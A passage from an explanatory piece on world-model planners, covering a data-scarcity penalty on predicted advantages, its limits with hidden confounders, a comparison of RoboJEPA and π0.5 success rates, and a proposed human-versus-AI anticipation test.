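The lack of data is greater when the recordings rarely contain one of the two actions. Suppose the model predicts an advantage of 0.3 and its error is 0.05. If the lack of data is 2, the score is 0.3 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.2, and the planner can trust the choice. If it is 10, the score is 0.3 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.2, and the engineers should collect more data first. In a simulated block-pushing task, decisions that passed the test had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest.

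This is a promising way to make a model's uncertainty estimates more accurate, but it assumes that the recordings contain no hidden confounders. In the van example, drivers often braked and often didn't, so the data would seem adequate, and the decision not to brake could pass the test. The experiments also involved only one decision per scene rather than a long sequence.

Jena and colleagues propose running a world-model planner and a direct policy on the same tasks under the same conditions, and reporting the difference for each ability separately. An overall average can hide differences between abilities. For example, RoboJEPA's three success rates average 48%, compared with 19% for π0.5, which has no world model. π0.5 never succeeded at lifting an object, but it did much better than RoboJEPA at picking one up and placing it elsewhere (53% to 27%). The comparison isn't a fair test of world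 models, because RoboJEPA received a picture of the goal while π0.5 received written instructions, and the two were trained differently.

Testing whether an AI system anticipates better than people would also require a human competitor. A person, a direct policy and a world-model planner would each get the same camera views and the same time to respond, on streets none of them had seen. The streets would have to include rare dangers, such as a child behind a van, because all three would probably do well on an ordinary day.
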